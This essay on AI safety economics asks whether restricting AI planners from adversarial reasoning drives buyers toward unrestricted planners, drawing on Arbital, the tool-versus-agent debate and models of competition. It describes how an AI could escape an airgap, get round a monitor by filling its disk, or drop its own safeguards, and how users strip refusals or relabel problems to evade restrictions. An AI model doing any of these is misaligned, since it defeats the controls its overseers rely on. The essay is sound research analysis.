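# Whether the capability cost of restricting AI planners drives developers and customers to unrestricted ones

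## What a restricted planner is and why the restriction costs something

An AI planner is a program that searches for a course of action that achieves a given goal. Firms use planners to route vans, schedule machines and probe computer networks for weaknesses. A sufficiently capable planner can also find plans that its owner would hate, such as meeting a target by disabling the monitor that checks the target. Some researchers in AI safety have therefore proposed a restricted planner, which its designers prevent from doing adversarial reasoning. Adversarial reasoning means working out how a safeguard, a rule or an opponent could be defeated, whether in order to attack or to defend. An unrestricted planner has similar ability but no such limit.

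Much legitimate work, however, requires adversarial reasoning. Auditors ask how an embezzler would hide a payment, and locksmiths ask how a burglar would open a door. A planner that cannot reason this way is less useful to some users, and critics of the proposal expect those users, and the developers who compete for them, to move to unrestricted planners. How serious this objection is depends first on how much less useful the restriction makes the planner, which depends on what the designers remove and how they remove it.

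### Planning as search

A textbook planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions (facts that must be true beforehand) and effects (facts that are true afterwards). For example, driving a van to the depot requires a driver and fuel. Its effect is that the van is at the depot, which is a precondition for loading it. The planner works forward from the starting state or backward from the goal, linking actions until they connect the two. The only test of a plan is whether the goal is true at the end, so the planner will include switching off an alarm if that action is available and shortens the chain.

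Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this picture to AI systems far more capable than a van scheduler. He did so on Arbital, an online encyclopedia where he wrote many pages on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* describes an advanced AI as a bundle of searches. If the task is to put one strawberry on a plate, the system searches the strategies it can represent for one that results in a strawberry on a plate. Yudkowsky's principle is that designers should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them and then rely on it finding none.

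His example is an AI that its developers want to keep off the Internet. The usual precaution is an airgap, which means the machine has no network connection. But an airgap matters as a main defence only if something inside the machine is searching for a route to the Internet, and in that case the developers are relying on having thought of every route. A capable search may cover kinds of strategy they never considered. Arbital mentions varying the computer's memory accesses so that the hardware gives off mobile-phone signals, and persuading an operator to open the connection, but concedes that neither is really an unexpected strategy, since a person wrote both down. Even a search that finds no route has wasted computing power. Developers should instead ask how to build an AI that would do nothing on the Internet if somebody connected it by mistake.

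Yudkowsky would still keep the airgap. He compares it to the concrete containment shell of a nuclear power plant, which engineers build even though the core should never melt down if the plant runs as planned. If the AI did try to escape, the developers should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed.

### Three ways to restrict

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* sorts safety measures by how they treat an AI's search. Directing means giving the AI goals good enough that a successful search in some domain would be acceptable. Limiting means the AI searches a domain only after its programmers have whitelisted it. Opposing means trying to stop a search from succeeding while it runs. A restricted planner is an example of limiting. Designers could try to build one by leaving a region of strategies unsearched or by keeping the planner from learning the facts it would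 need there.

A planner with an unsearched region may well represent that its machine has an off switch or that a bank has a vault, but it never extends a plan into that region. In the Internet example, a system limited in this way would do nothing with a sudden network feed, because no programmer had approved the new domain.

It is hard to keep an AI ignorant of one subject while it predicts everything else well. GreaterWrong's *Epistemic exclusion*, a page that Yudkowsky last edited in December 2015, illustrates the problem with an AI that must predict everything in the world except the contents of one basement. Because facts are connected, a system under pressure to predict the rest of the house would probably construct something that served as a model of the basement, even if it wasn't labelled as one. The page's mathematical example is a program that is good at arithmetic but cannot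 determine whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to nine, so the rule of casting out nines shows that it is not prime, and so does multiplying 3 by 111. The designers would have to block both of these methods and any others that give the answer. According to the page, a partial exclusion might be good enough in practice, since most reasons for wanting one do not require perfect ignorance of one subject and perfect prediction of all others.

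An output filter is a separate system that blocks or redirects certain requests or answers without changing the model. Yudkowsky's scheme classes this as opposing, because the model can still work out the forbidden plan and the filter has to catch it. Under his principle, a filter can be a fallback, like the containment shell, but should not be the main defence.

The difference matters for evidence as well as for safety, because output filters are common but no developer appears to have deployed a general planner that leaves adversarial strategies unsearched. A filter blocks some requests, including harmless ones by mistake (false positives), and the user can see each refusal. A planner that leaves some strategies unsearched may refuse nothing and return a worse plan than it could have, with no sign that anything is missing. Measurements of filters are therefore useful for estimating how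 often customers need adversarial reasoning, but much less useful for estimating how good a plan remains without it.

### Where the cost comes from

Companies test their networks by paying friendly attackers to break in, which is called penetration testing. Hoffmann (2013), a computer scientist at Saarland University, describes choosing attacks as a planning problem under uncertainty, because an attacker starts with incomplete knowledge of how the network is set up. Hoffmann reports in *Simulated Penetration Testing* that the testing industry has used classical planners commercially since 2010 to find dangerous combinations of known weaknesses.

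A hypothetical company keeps customer records in a database, and its security planner works from a list of things an intruder could do.

| Intruder's action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit a flaw in the web server | Internet access | Control of the web server |
| Read a password left in a settings file | Control of the web server | Database password |
| Deceive an employee with a false email | Internet access | Control of a laptop |
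| Read a password saved in the browser | Control of the laptop | Database password |
| Log in to the database | Database password | Customer records |

The search starts from Internet access, with the customer records as the goal, and returns two plans, one through the web server and one through the laptop. The company can afford one repair this month, so the planner tests each candidate by changing the list and searching again. If the web server is repaired, the route through the laptop still works. If staff learn to spot false emails, the route through the web server still works. If the database requires a one-time code as well as a password, the last action gains a precondition that nothing else on the list meets. The search then finds no plan, so the planner recommends the code.

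A planner under a ban on adversarial reasoning cannot run that test, because the test is a search for successful attacks. It can still work through a checklist, and one that ranks flaws by severity would probably put the web server first. Fixing the server is sensible, but it leaves the records exposed. The restriction keeps the company from learning how small weaknesses combine. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (2017) makes the same point about real methods. It compares attack planning with attack trees, a related technique that is easier to compute, and notes that the trees cannot find attacks that arise from combinations nobody foresaw.

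Researchers are still building on this kind of search. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) presents CHECKMATE, a system that combines a classical planner with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Classical planning assumes a complete description of the target and a known effect for every action, but testers rarely have either for someone else's network. In CHECKMATE, the language model works out the effects during the test. For example, if a scan finds a web application, that finding becomes a precondition for the next round of actions.

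Delivery scheduling uses the same machinery, but the actions are loading, driving and unloading, the obstacles are distance and traffic, and no opponent is trying to defeat the schedule. A thief who learns where a van parks every evening would be an opponent of sorts, but a dispatcher can handle that with a fixed rule about parking. The restriction therefore reduces the planner's value by very different amounts for the two buyers. The reduction depends on the affected share, which is the fraction of a buyer's work that needs adversarial reasoning, and the loss on affected work, which is the fraction of that work's value lost when the planner is restricted. Both are high for the security firm. The delivery firm's affected share is close to zero, so its loss on affected work hardly matters.

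### Narrow and broad restriction

The example assumed a broad restriction that rules out adversarial reasoning in general. A narrow restriction covers only the planner's own safeguards, such as its off switch or the monitor that reads its output. Under a narrow restriction, the security planner could search the whole table for its customer and would be barred only from making a similar table about itself.

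A ban on modelling minds gives some idea of how much a broad restriction on adversarial reasoning might take away. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that does not model minds, human or artificial, beyond some approved level of detail. Such a system could hardly manipulate its programmers, and it might still be excellent at engineering. Yet *Behaviorist genie* calls the restriction "very severe", in part because it rules out obvious ways of using the AI to work on alignment itself. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, commented on Arbital that it would be shocking if people accepted so large a loss of efficacy for safety, and he doubted that the restriction would make the safety problem much easier. The parallel with adversarial reasoning is imperfect. The planner in the example needs only a list of what an intruder can do, not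 a theory of the intruder's mind, so a ban on modelling minds would leave much of network security unaffected and would limit negotiation or fraud detection more.

The narrow restriction seems to sacrifice less usefulness, because few customers want plans that involve the planner's own off switch. The exceptions are companies that want the planner to secure the machines it runs on and AI developers that want help finding holes in their own safeguards. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* that training an AI to avoid specific deceptive thoughts does little harm to its work, whereas training it to avoid recombining useful patterns of thought in new ways would cripple it.

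That contrast also explains why designers may be unable to impose only the narrow restriction. A capable search for ways to fetch coffee will by default include ways to avoid being switched off, because a machine that is off can't fetch coffee. Adding special clauses tends to create the same problem in another form. If the designers reward the AI for having an off switch, its best plan is to keep the switch and stop people from pressing it. If they then reward it for shutting down whenever the operators want that, its best plan is to influence what the operators want. Arbital calls how to implement the non-adversarial principle "a major open problem".

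Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general problem. Suppose a planner ranks its options by a score *U*, and the designers reject its top option, *X*. They add a penalty *P* that covers *X*. The planner now ranks by *U* + *P*, and the new winner is often *X′*, the option most like *X* that *P* fails to cover. For example, a planner banned from disabling its monitor could still fill the monitor's disk until it stops recording. According to the page, this should happen under three conditions. The system must choose by results, so that whatever made *X* attractive also makes similar options attractive. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all of those options, unlike noughts and crosses, where a designer can forbid the centre square and be certain that no other square is secretly equivalent to it. The designers must also lack a complete specification of what they value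 in the domain, since otherwise they could write that in instead of adding penalties.

Arbital's proposed remedy is to list what is permitted and exclude the rest. But a monitor is ordinary software on an ordinary server, so a planner allowed to search for ways past ordinary monitoring software already has everything it needs to get past its own monitor, unless it can recognise its own safeguards however they are described. Recognising them requires the kind of model of the safeguards that the designers hoped to leave out. A whitelist strict enough to be safe would probably have to exclude much of network security too, which would turn the narrow restriction into the broad one.

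Christiano replied, in the discussion below the same page, that sensible people would not build a system that maximises something subject to a list of exceptions, because such designs look doomed for many reasons. Yudkowsky traced their disagreement to whether advanced AI systems will choose from a rich space of options by maximising anything. Christiano had in mind agents that do what an overseer would approve of, but Yudkowsky expected that such agents, once fully specified, would also turn out to be maximising something.

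The argument is weakest when applied to existing planners. An engineer who writes out every action by hand, as in the table, can impose a narrow restriction by leaving the planner's own safeguards off the list, and the problem is then as closed as noughts and crosses. The argument gets stronger as the list becomes more open-ended. In a system like CHECKMATE, a language model supplies the effects during the run, so no engineer has inspected every consequence in advance.

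Planners that write code may also drop their own safeguards. GreaterWrong's *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* warns that an AI indifferent to a safeguard in its own program would tend to leave it out of the next version, as it would any other code that served no goal. If a narrow restriction works by keeping safeguards out of the planner's view, the planner would also need a reason to preserve them.

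### The alignment tax

Researchers call this kind of cost an alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, by markovial on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical safety research, defines it as what developers must spend or give up to make an AI system aligned, beyond what an unaligned one would require. This can include money, developers' time, computing power or lost performance. If the tax is zero, the aligned system performs just as well and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the maximum, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, leaving a choice between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. markovial expects real cases to fall between these extremes. The tax on a restricted planner depends on the buyer, since a broad restriction could come near the maximum for a firm that sells penetration tests and near zero for one that delivers parcels.

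Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax in a talk that EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, dates to 3 April 2020. One is to get people to accept it. EA Forum's *alignment tax* explains that this can mean persuading individual developers or helping groups coordinate so that they accept it together. The other is to reduce the tax, either by speeding up work on algorithms that people already know how to align or by making other algorithms easier to align. For planners, the most valuable reduction would be a method of imposing the narrow restriction without the broad one. However, the tax is a gap between two systems, so it rises if unrestricted planners become better at adversarial work while restricted ones do not improve.

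## The argument that restricted planners will be replaced, and its parallel with tool AI

An alignment tax does no damage to safety as long as people pay it. Critics of restricted planners expect displacement instead, meaning that customers or developers will move from the restricted system to a less restricted one because of the tax. Their argument has five steps:

1. The restriction lowers capability, so a restricted planner does some of a buyer's work worse than an unrestricted planner would.
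2. Buyers notice the difference.
3. A less restricted rival is available to them.
4. Buyers switch to the rival, or developers expect them to switch and drop the restriction first.
5. The restriction therefore fails to lower the total risk from AI planners.

Researchers can measure the loss of capability by giving the same tasks to a system with and without a safeguard. But most safeguards they can test this way are output filters, and testing filters provides little evidence about how much worse a restricted planner's plans would be.

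Buyers notice a filter's refusals immediately, but they might learn of a gap in a restricted planner's advice only through a rival's demonstration or a break-in. Surveys and choice experiments measure what buyers believe they are giving up, which may be far from what they actually give up.

Whether a rival is available depends on what developers sell and on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run privately and alter. It also depends on the law, because a restriction that binds every developer leaves buyers with no legal alternative. The best evidence about switching is what customers and developers did when a safeguard put them at a disadvantage. Formal models of competition can help estimate how large the loss of capability must be before switching is worthwhile.

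Critics often say little about how switching affects total risk. Suppose that ten firms use restricted planners and three of them switch to a rival's unrestricted planner. If risk grows with the number of unrestricted planners in use, the restriction still does some good at the other seven. If a single unrestricted planner could do the worst damage, the rival's planner was already dangerous before anyone switched to it, and the capability cost of restriction has little to do with the problem. If the firms that leave end up with a developer who is careless in other ways, the result could also be worse than having no restriction. The argument is most convincing where harm is roughly proportional to use and most users leave.

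### Karnofsky's proposal and the replies to it

Much of this argument is older than the proposal for restricted planners. In 2011 and 2012, people who worried about advanced AI debated tool AI, which only informs or advises, and agent AI, which acts on its own. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

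Karnofsky's example, in the part of his critique reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely results and the other options that scored well, while the agent executes the action. He thought that programmers could nearly always separate calculating an action from executing it, and that a system that only did the first would still be extraordinarily useful.

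Karnofsky had already heard the objection that teams would build agents anyway to outrace each other. He did not deny that this could happen, but answered that a programmer greedy enough to release an agent against conventional wisdom would not use a theory of safe agents either, since that would also slow the project down. He therefore proposed security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. In terms of the five steps, he accepted that some people would want the unrestricted rival and proposed to make it unavailable. A commenter on his post doubted that this could last. The commenter supposed that by 2080 any student with $200 might be able to buy enough computing power to build an agent, and safety would depend on a "gentleman's agreement" not to.

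A year earlier, Karnofsky had discussed the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, in an email exchange that they edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to turn the tool into an agent by adding a main loop, a short program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best action and carries it out. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." Tallinn also suggested that groups with competing tools would be under enormous pressure to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but thought this hardly mattered, because the first reckless person to switch on such a system would probably win before any competition developed.

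In reply to Karnofsky's 2012 critique, Yudkowsky argued that a planner that only gives advice was neither as simple nor as safe as it sounded. The program still has to search, and it has to explain its answer to someone who may be unable to check it. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move was a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that almost all software works as a tool, noting that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without a person's approval. He thought that designers have a machine consult a human mainly when the human can do something the machine still can't, because otherwise the consultation takes too much effort or adds too little.

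In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, offered a different reason to expect agents. If somebody asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources at hand, one of those resources is the tool itself, which is intelligent and tireless. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter. A complicated plan that doesn't explicitly propose this might still have the same effect as a by-product, or might lead people to consult the tool so often that they end up acting for it.

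Armstrong's mechanism could operate in a world with one developer and no rivals, so it is an argument that tools are unstable. When commenters pressed him, Armstrong said that he could set up a toy case in which the argument held, but that working out how far it generalised to the real world was a much longer project. The commenters' own experience was closer to displacement. One of them, describing how system administrators automate their work, called the path from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression". An administrator first writes a script that reports what should be done, then lets it act alone once its reports have proved reliable. Another commenter asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more like an agent when each small change seemed a good idea at the time.

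### Gwern's two claims

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by an independent researcher who writes as Gwern, makes the fullest case that agents will displace tools. Gwern makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that agents are worth more to their users. The second is that agents become more intelligent than tools because they choose their own actions and data.

The economic claim rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As engineers speed up some steps of a process, the remaining steps take up a larger share of the total time. If human approval accounts for half of the delay in a high-frequency trading system, even infinitely fast software could only double the system's speed. More generally, if the human takes a fraction *h* of the original time, improving the machine can't speed up the whole process by more than a factor of 1/*h*. Keeping a human in the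 loop therefore slows the process by a larger factor as the machine gets faster.

Humans can add errors as well as delay. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 players increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. He concedes that regulation, odd local circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

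Sytsma (2025) tried to quantify the economic claim in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The model compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI can replace both, and people can copy it as needed. Agent World's economy grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6), and by 2045 it was between three and four times as large as Tool World's (the exact multiple varies slightly within the report).

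Sytsma calls the direction of the result unsurprising, because the model limits Tool World by the growth of the human population but doesn't limit Agent World in this way. The model also assumes that the safety problems of agents are solved. Even so, Tool World did better in about 2 percent of the simulations, in which the agents were inefficient and short of computing power. The model estimates what a whole economy would lose by having no agents at all, which is a poor guide to whether a particular firm would switch. It is a worse guide to restricted planners, which may act as freely as any agent without ever reasoning about opponents.

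Gwern supports the claim about intelligence partly with what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose only to communicate, which makes it a tool, so it can match a tool wherever actions don't help and beat it wherever they do, given enough data to learn the difference. As one example of the gains from choosing, he cites a simple learning problem in which a program that selects its own training examples can reduce the number it needs for an error of *ε* from the order of 1/*ε* to the order of log(1/*ε*). A standard illustration is finding a hidden boundary on a line. With random points, locating the boundary to within 1 percent takes on the order of a hundred examples. A program that picks each point itself needs about seven, because it can halve the remaining interval every time.

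Most of Gwern's other examples concern choices made inside the program or during its training. Some neural networks learn which parts of an input to attend to, some adjust how long they compute, and some learning systems tune the design of other networks. But developers can use all of these methods to build a system that only gives advice once trained. A Go program that learned by playing against itself, for example, can still suggest moves for a person to make. Gwern's examples are good evidence that the best tools will come from training in which the system makes choices, but weaker evidence that buyers will abandon tools, so the prediction about displacement depends mostly on the economic claim.

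### Services and prediction models

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, rejected the assumption that advanced AI would be a single agent. "In this picture agents are not central, they are products," he said in a talk that EA Global published as *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018). The full version, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), describes a collection of AI services for tasks such as translation or engineering design. One service develops new services, so the collection can become as general as a single agent, and its progress doesn't depend on any agent rewriting itself.

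Drexler does not deny that people will build useful agents, but he contends that a general-purpose agent offers no compelling value beyond what the services already provide, and that competition gives firms little reason to hand their strategic decisions to AI. He regards human oversight of design work as a source of value, whereas in Gwern's trading example it is a disadvantage. Both could be right about different jobs. An architect's client wants to see the drawings before construction starts, and a day's delay matters little, while a trading firm loses money if it is delayed by a fraction of a second. Drexler also allows that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing. Critics added that a single learning algorithm might one day outperform all the services combined, and that somebody would then use it to build an agent for profit.

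A more recent reply to Gwern argues that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. It says that most of a language model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text in a fixed body of data, which is as far from acting in the world as training can be. For GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, it attributes 99.9 percent of the computing power to the predictor and the rest to a light adapter that made it a useful chatbot. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does, so the proportion is probably out of date. The reply also doesn't dispute that people would build agents, and because it is about where the intelligence comes from, it doesn't address the economic claim.

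Drexler's picture suggests a way for restricted planners to stay in use. A buyer who needs adversarial reasoning for a small part of its work could use a restricted planner for everything else and buy the adversarial part as a separate service, much as firms now hire penetration testers. Adversarial reasoning would then take place at a few specialised suppliers, where it might be easier to supervise. This arrangement works only if the adversarial tasks can be cleanly separated from the rest, and if the specialist doesn't offer to do all of them.

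### Tools and agents from 2020 to 2026

Language models at first seemed to support Karnofsky's view. They answered questions, did nothing between prompts, and were much less goal-directed than many theorists had expected of systems that could write so well. But within a few weeks of OpenAI opening access to GPT-3 in June 2020, a user had connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it run by itself. By 2023 OpenAI was offering plugins that let its models browse the web and use other software. Hobbyists were also running models in loops, as Tallinn had imagined, though early attempts such as AutoGPT mostly failed to finish their tasks.

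By 2025 the large developers were openly selling agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects their statements. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents". The companies had a commercial interest in making these statements, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who collected them, had long predicted this outcome.

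Measurements of ability support the same conclusion. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a system succeeds half of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a length of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR considers its tasks unreliable beyond that length.

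Under commercial pressure, developers and users did move to agents, but mostly by converting the tools they already had rather than replacing them with a separate kind of system. The same underlying model can now answer a question in a chat window or work for hours in a code base. If the tool AI debate is a guide to restricted planners, the ease of converting them into unrestricted ones matters at least as much as the capability they lose by being restricted.

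### How close the parallel is

A tool AI's lack of agency is a disadvantage on nearly every task, because somebody has to carry out what the tool recommends. Restricting a planner's adversarial reasoning matters only for tasks that involve an opponent. A delivery firm that refused to use agents would have to pay a dispatcher to approve every route, but with a restricted planner it might lose only an occasional plan for guarding its depot. Buyers with few tasks that involve an opponent therefore face less pressure to switch to unrestricted planners than the history of tool AI suggests.

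Amdahl's law narrows this difference. Suppose a software project takes 100 hours of human work, including five for a security review that requires adversarial reasoning.

| Speed of planner on work it can do | Restricted planner, with a person doing the review | Unrestricted planner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times human speed | 14.5 hours | 10 hours |
| 100 times human speed | 5.95 hours | 1 hour |

The restriction makes the project take 45 percent longer with the slower planners and almost six times as long with the faster ones, although the review was only 5 percent of the original work in both cases. The calculation assumes that everything else has to wait for the review and that no specialist service can do it faster. A software firm that reviews every release may well meet both conditions, but a delivery firm that checks its depots once a year meets neither, so the check remains a small share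 of its work.

The affected share can also rise because of what other people do. In their correspondence, Tallinn remarked that narrow AI systems leave the people who rely on them vulnerable to attacks in domains the systems handle badly. A broadly restricted planner is weak in the domain that attackers use. If thieves and hackers acquire unrestricted planners, a firm that had little need for adversarial reasoning may need much more of it, either from its own planner or from somebody else's. Tool AI faced similar pressure from competitors in the race for speed, but restricted planners would face it from criminals as well.

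The two cases differ most in how easily a tool can be turned into an agent and a restricted planner into an unrestricted one. A contributor to the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* pointed out that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by replacing "display the plan" with "execute the plan" throughout the program. This small change is enough because the tool has already found the plan. A planner that doesn't search adversarial strategies hasn't found an adversarial plan, so changing its last step wouldn't make it execute one.

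How much protection a restriction gives depends on how its designers built it. An output filter gives the least, because whoever controls the machine can remove it and use the model directly. People also remove trained refusals from open-weight models. If the restriction is a hand-written list of permitted actions, anyone who can edit the list can undo it. A user who can't remove the restriction may still get around it by relabelling the problem. Because the same search method can plan a van's route or an intrusion into a database, the user could describe an intruder's actions as roads and depots and ask for the shortest delivery route.

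Relabelling works only if the user already knows the intruder's actions and their effects. In a system like CHECKMATE, the language model supplies much of that knowledge during the test. If the designers of a restricted planner had kept such knowledge out of its training, a user would have to add it through further training, which takes data, money and skill. Nobody appears to have measured how much. It would almost certainly be more work than adding a main loop, but only one person has to do it if the result is a file that others can download.

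Armstrong's mechanism might be weaker in a restricted planner. The best plan for many goals may be to remove the planner's restriction, but even a narrow restriction should keep the planner from arriving at that plan. The planner could still reach a similar result without thinking about how to defeat anything. For example, if a manager asks how to improve the company's network security, "buy an unrestricted planner" is good advice.

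Gwern's claim about intelligence raises the harder question of whether practice in adversarial reasoning makes a planner better at everything else. His trivial proof applies here too, because an unrestricted planner can leave its adversarial abilities unused and so should never do worse than a restricted one. But the proof doesn't show whether it does any better on work that has no opponent, such as scheduling vans, and a buyer of van schedules has no reason to pay for an ability that stays unused.

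The nearest evidence comes from Go. Gwern recalls that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. He also notes that programs trained only on human games can have serious trouble with ladders, a simple chasing sequence, when an opponent plays one so bad that no human would have tried it. Human games contain no examples of the right response. A program will have learned that response if it has explored such positions or trained against opponents that force it into them.

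Go is a contest, however, so practice against an opponent is practice at the task itself. Self-play also trained AlphaGo to win instead of to imitate people, and it produced positions that no human game had contained. A scheduling program could get both benefits without an opponent, from a simulator full of traffic jams and broken-down vans. The ladder example does suggest that a planner trained only on ordinary cases will do badly in strange ones, and an adversary is an efficient way to find strange cases. But the Go results don't show whether adversarial training carries over from contests to routing, chemistry or bookkeeping.

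If it does carry over, designers will find it difficult to keep both the benefit and the restriction. A planner that has practised defeating opponents has learned how to do it, so the designers would have to stop it from using that knowledge. The design would then rely less on leaving some strategies unsearched and more on filtering the planner's output, which is the restriction that users can most easily remove.

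## Models of competition between restricted and unrestricted systems

### A buyer's choice

A buyer considering leaving a restricted planner has to weigh the restriction's drawbacks against its benefits, and ask whether someone else could do the adversarial work. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine.

Suppose a firm's planning work is worth *V* a year when an unrestricted planner does all of it. A restricted planner loses a fraction *d* of the value on the affected share *f*, so the same work is worth *V*(1 − *fd*). Some buyers also value a planner more because it is restricted, perhaps because it reassures their own customers. This trust premium, *t*, adds to the total. A buyer can also send only the affected work to a second, unrestricted supplier, which costs *k* in fees and administration. The buyer then loses nothing on the affected work but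 earns the premium only on the fraction 1 − *f* that stays behind. The three options are worth:

- *V*(1 − *fd*) + *t* if the restricted planner does everything
- *V* if the unrestricted planner does everything
- *V* + (1 − *f*)*t* − *k* if the buyer splits the work

The table compares three imaginary buyers, with *V* = 100, *d* = 0.6 and *k* = 5.

| Buyer | *f* | *t* | All restricted | All unrestricted | Split | Best choice |
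|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General office | 0.05 | 4 | **101** | 100 | 98.8 | Stay |
| Security firm | 0.7 | 4 | 62 | **100** | 96.2 | Leave |
| Online platform with its own incident team | 0.2 | 10 | 98 | 100 | **103** | Split |

The office loses 3 from the restriction and gains 4 from trust, so it stays with the restricted planner. The security firm loses 42, more than any plausible trust premium would cover. The platform loses 12 and gains 10, so it would leave if it had to choose one planner for everything. By splitting its work, it keeps 8 of the trust premium and pays 5 for the second supplier.

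An average tax hides these differences. Imagine a market of 90 such offices, five security firms and five platforms. The average buyer loses 5.4 to the restriction and has a trust premium of 4.3. With these averages, the formulas give 98.9 for both staying and splitting, which is below 100, so a forecaster would predict that everyone leaves. In fact 90 buyers stay, five leave and five split. The unrestricted supplier gets only 6 percent of all the work, but that includes half of the work that needs adversarial reasoning. A restricted supplier could therefore keep nearly all of its customers and still lose many of the uses that worried the restriction's designers.

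A small rise in the affected share would also reverse the office's decision. The office stays only while *Vfd* is less than *t*, which here means an affected share below about 6.7 percent. If a wave of break-ins raised the share from 5 to 7 percent, the office would leave.

A cheaper second supplier would have mixed effects on how much work the restricted planner gets. Once *k* fell below 2.8, the office would start to split its work between the two suppliers. If *k* fell below 1.2, the security firm would also prefer splitting to leaving, and the restricted planner would regain 30 percent of the firm's work.

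These results assume that the two planners cost the same, do ordinary work equally well and are equally easy to adopt. They also assume that buyers know *f* and *d*. A security firm that believed *d* was zero would value the restricted planner at 104 and keep using it, unknowingly losing 42 a year.

### Whether a seller keeps the restriction

Most buyers in the invented market prefer a restricted planner, so a developer with the only one gets 94 percent of the work. If it dropped the restriction, it would sell the same product as its rival, and at equal prices each might expect about half. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to keep the restriction. If the market had 90 security firms, five offices and five platforms, the restricted planner would get only 9 percent of the work, and its developer would do better to drop the restriction and compete for half.

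*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analyses competition between language model developers who divide their investment among capabilities, such as mathematics and coding, to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. Developers with the same strengths can end up with the same mix of capabilities, but they may specialise if each is much better than the other at producing one capability. In one example with two developers and two capabilities, each developer is four times as productive in its own speciality, and there is a stable outcome in which each invests only in its speciality.

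Raman and colleagues also examined data from LM Arena, where people vote between models' answers, and OpenRouter, which gives users access to many developers' models. Developers improved more in the categories where they lagged but kept some of their strengths, and usage spread across more developers over time. This makes it more plausible that a seller of restricted planners could survive on ordinary work. However, developers in the model can't change what they are naturally good at, whereas a restricted developer could remove its main weakness by dropping the restriction. Developers' tendency to catch up where they lag suggests that it would be tempted to do so.

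### Racing for a single prize

Most formal models of competition and AI safety leave out customers. In these models, developers race to build a single powerful system, and whoever finishes first takes all or most of the benefit. Caution slows the whole project and nobody pays extra for it, so in the buyer's calculation the affected share is 1 and the trust premium is 0. The models are therefore a better guide to a contest between leading laboratories or states than to the market for delivery planners.

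*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

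Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, because who wins matters only if the project succeeds. The expected gain is therefore *εse*/*μ*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*, from the added risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

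Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point compared with taking no precautions, and *μ* measures in the same units how much the teams differ in ability. If ability varies widely compared with that one-point loss, so that *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. As *μ* approaches zero, the teams become almost equal in ability, the least cautious team wins, and safety falls to zero. In this model, a restriction can therefore survive if the alignment tax is small enough, but how small it has to be depends on the number of rivals and how much they mind losing.

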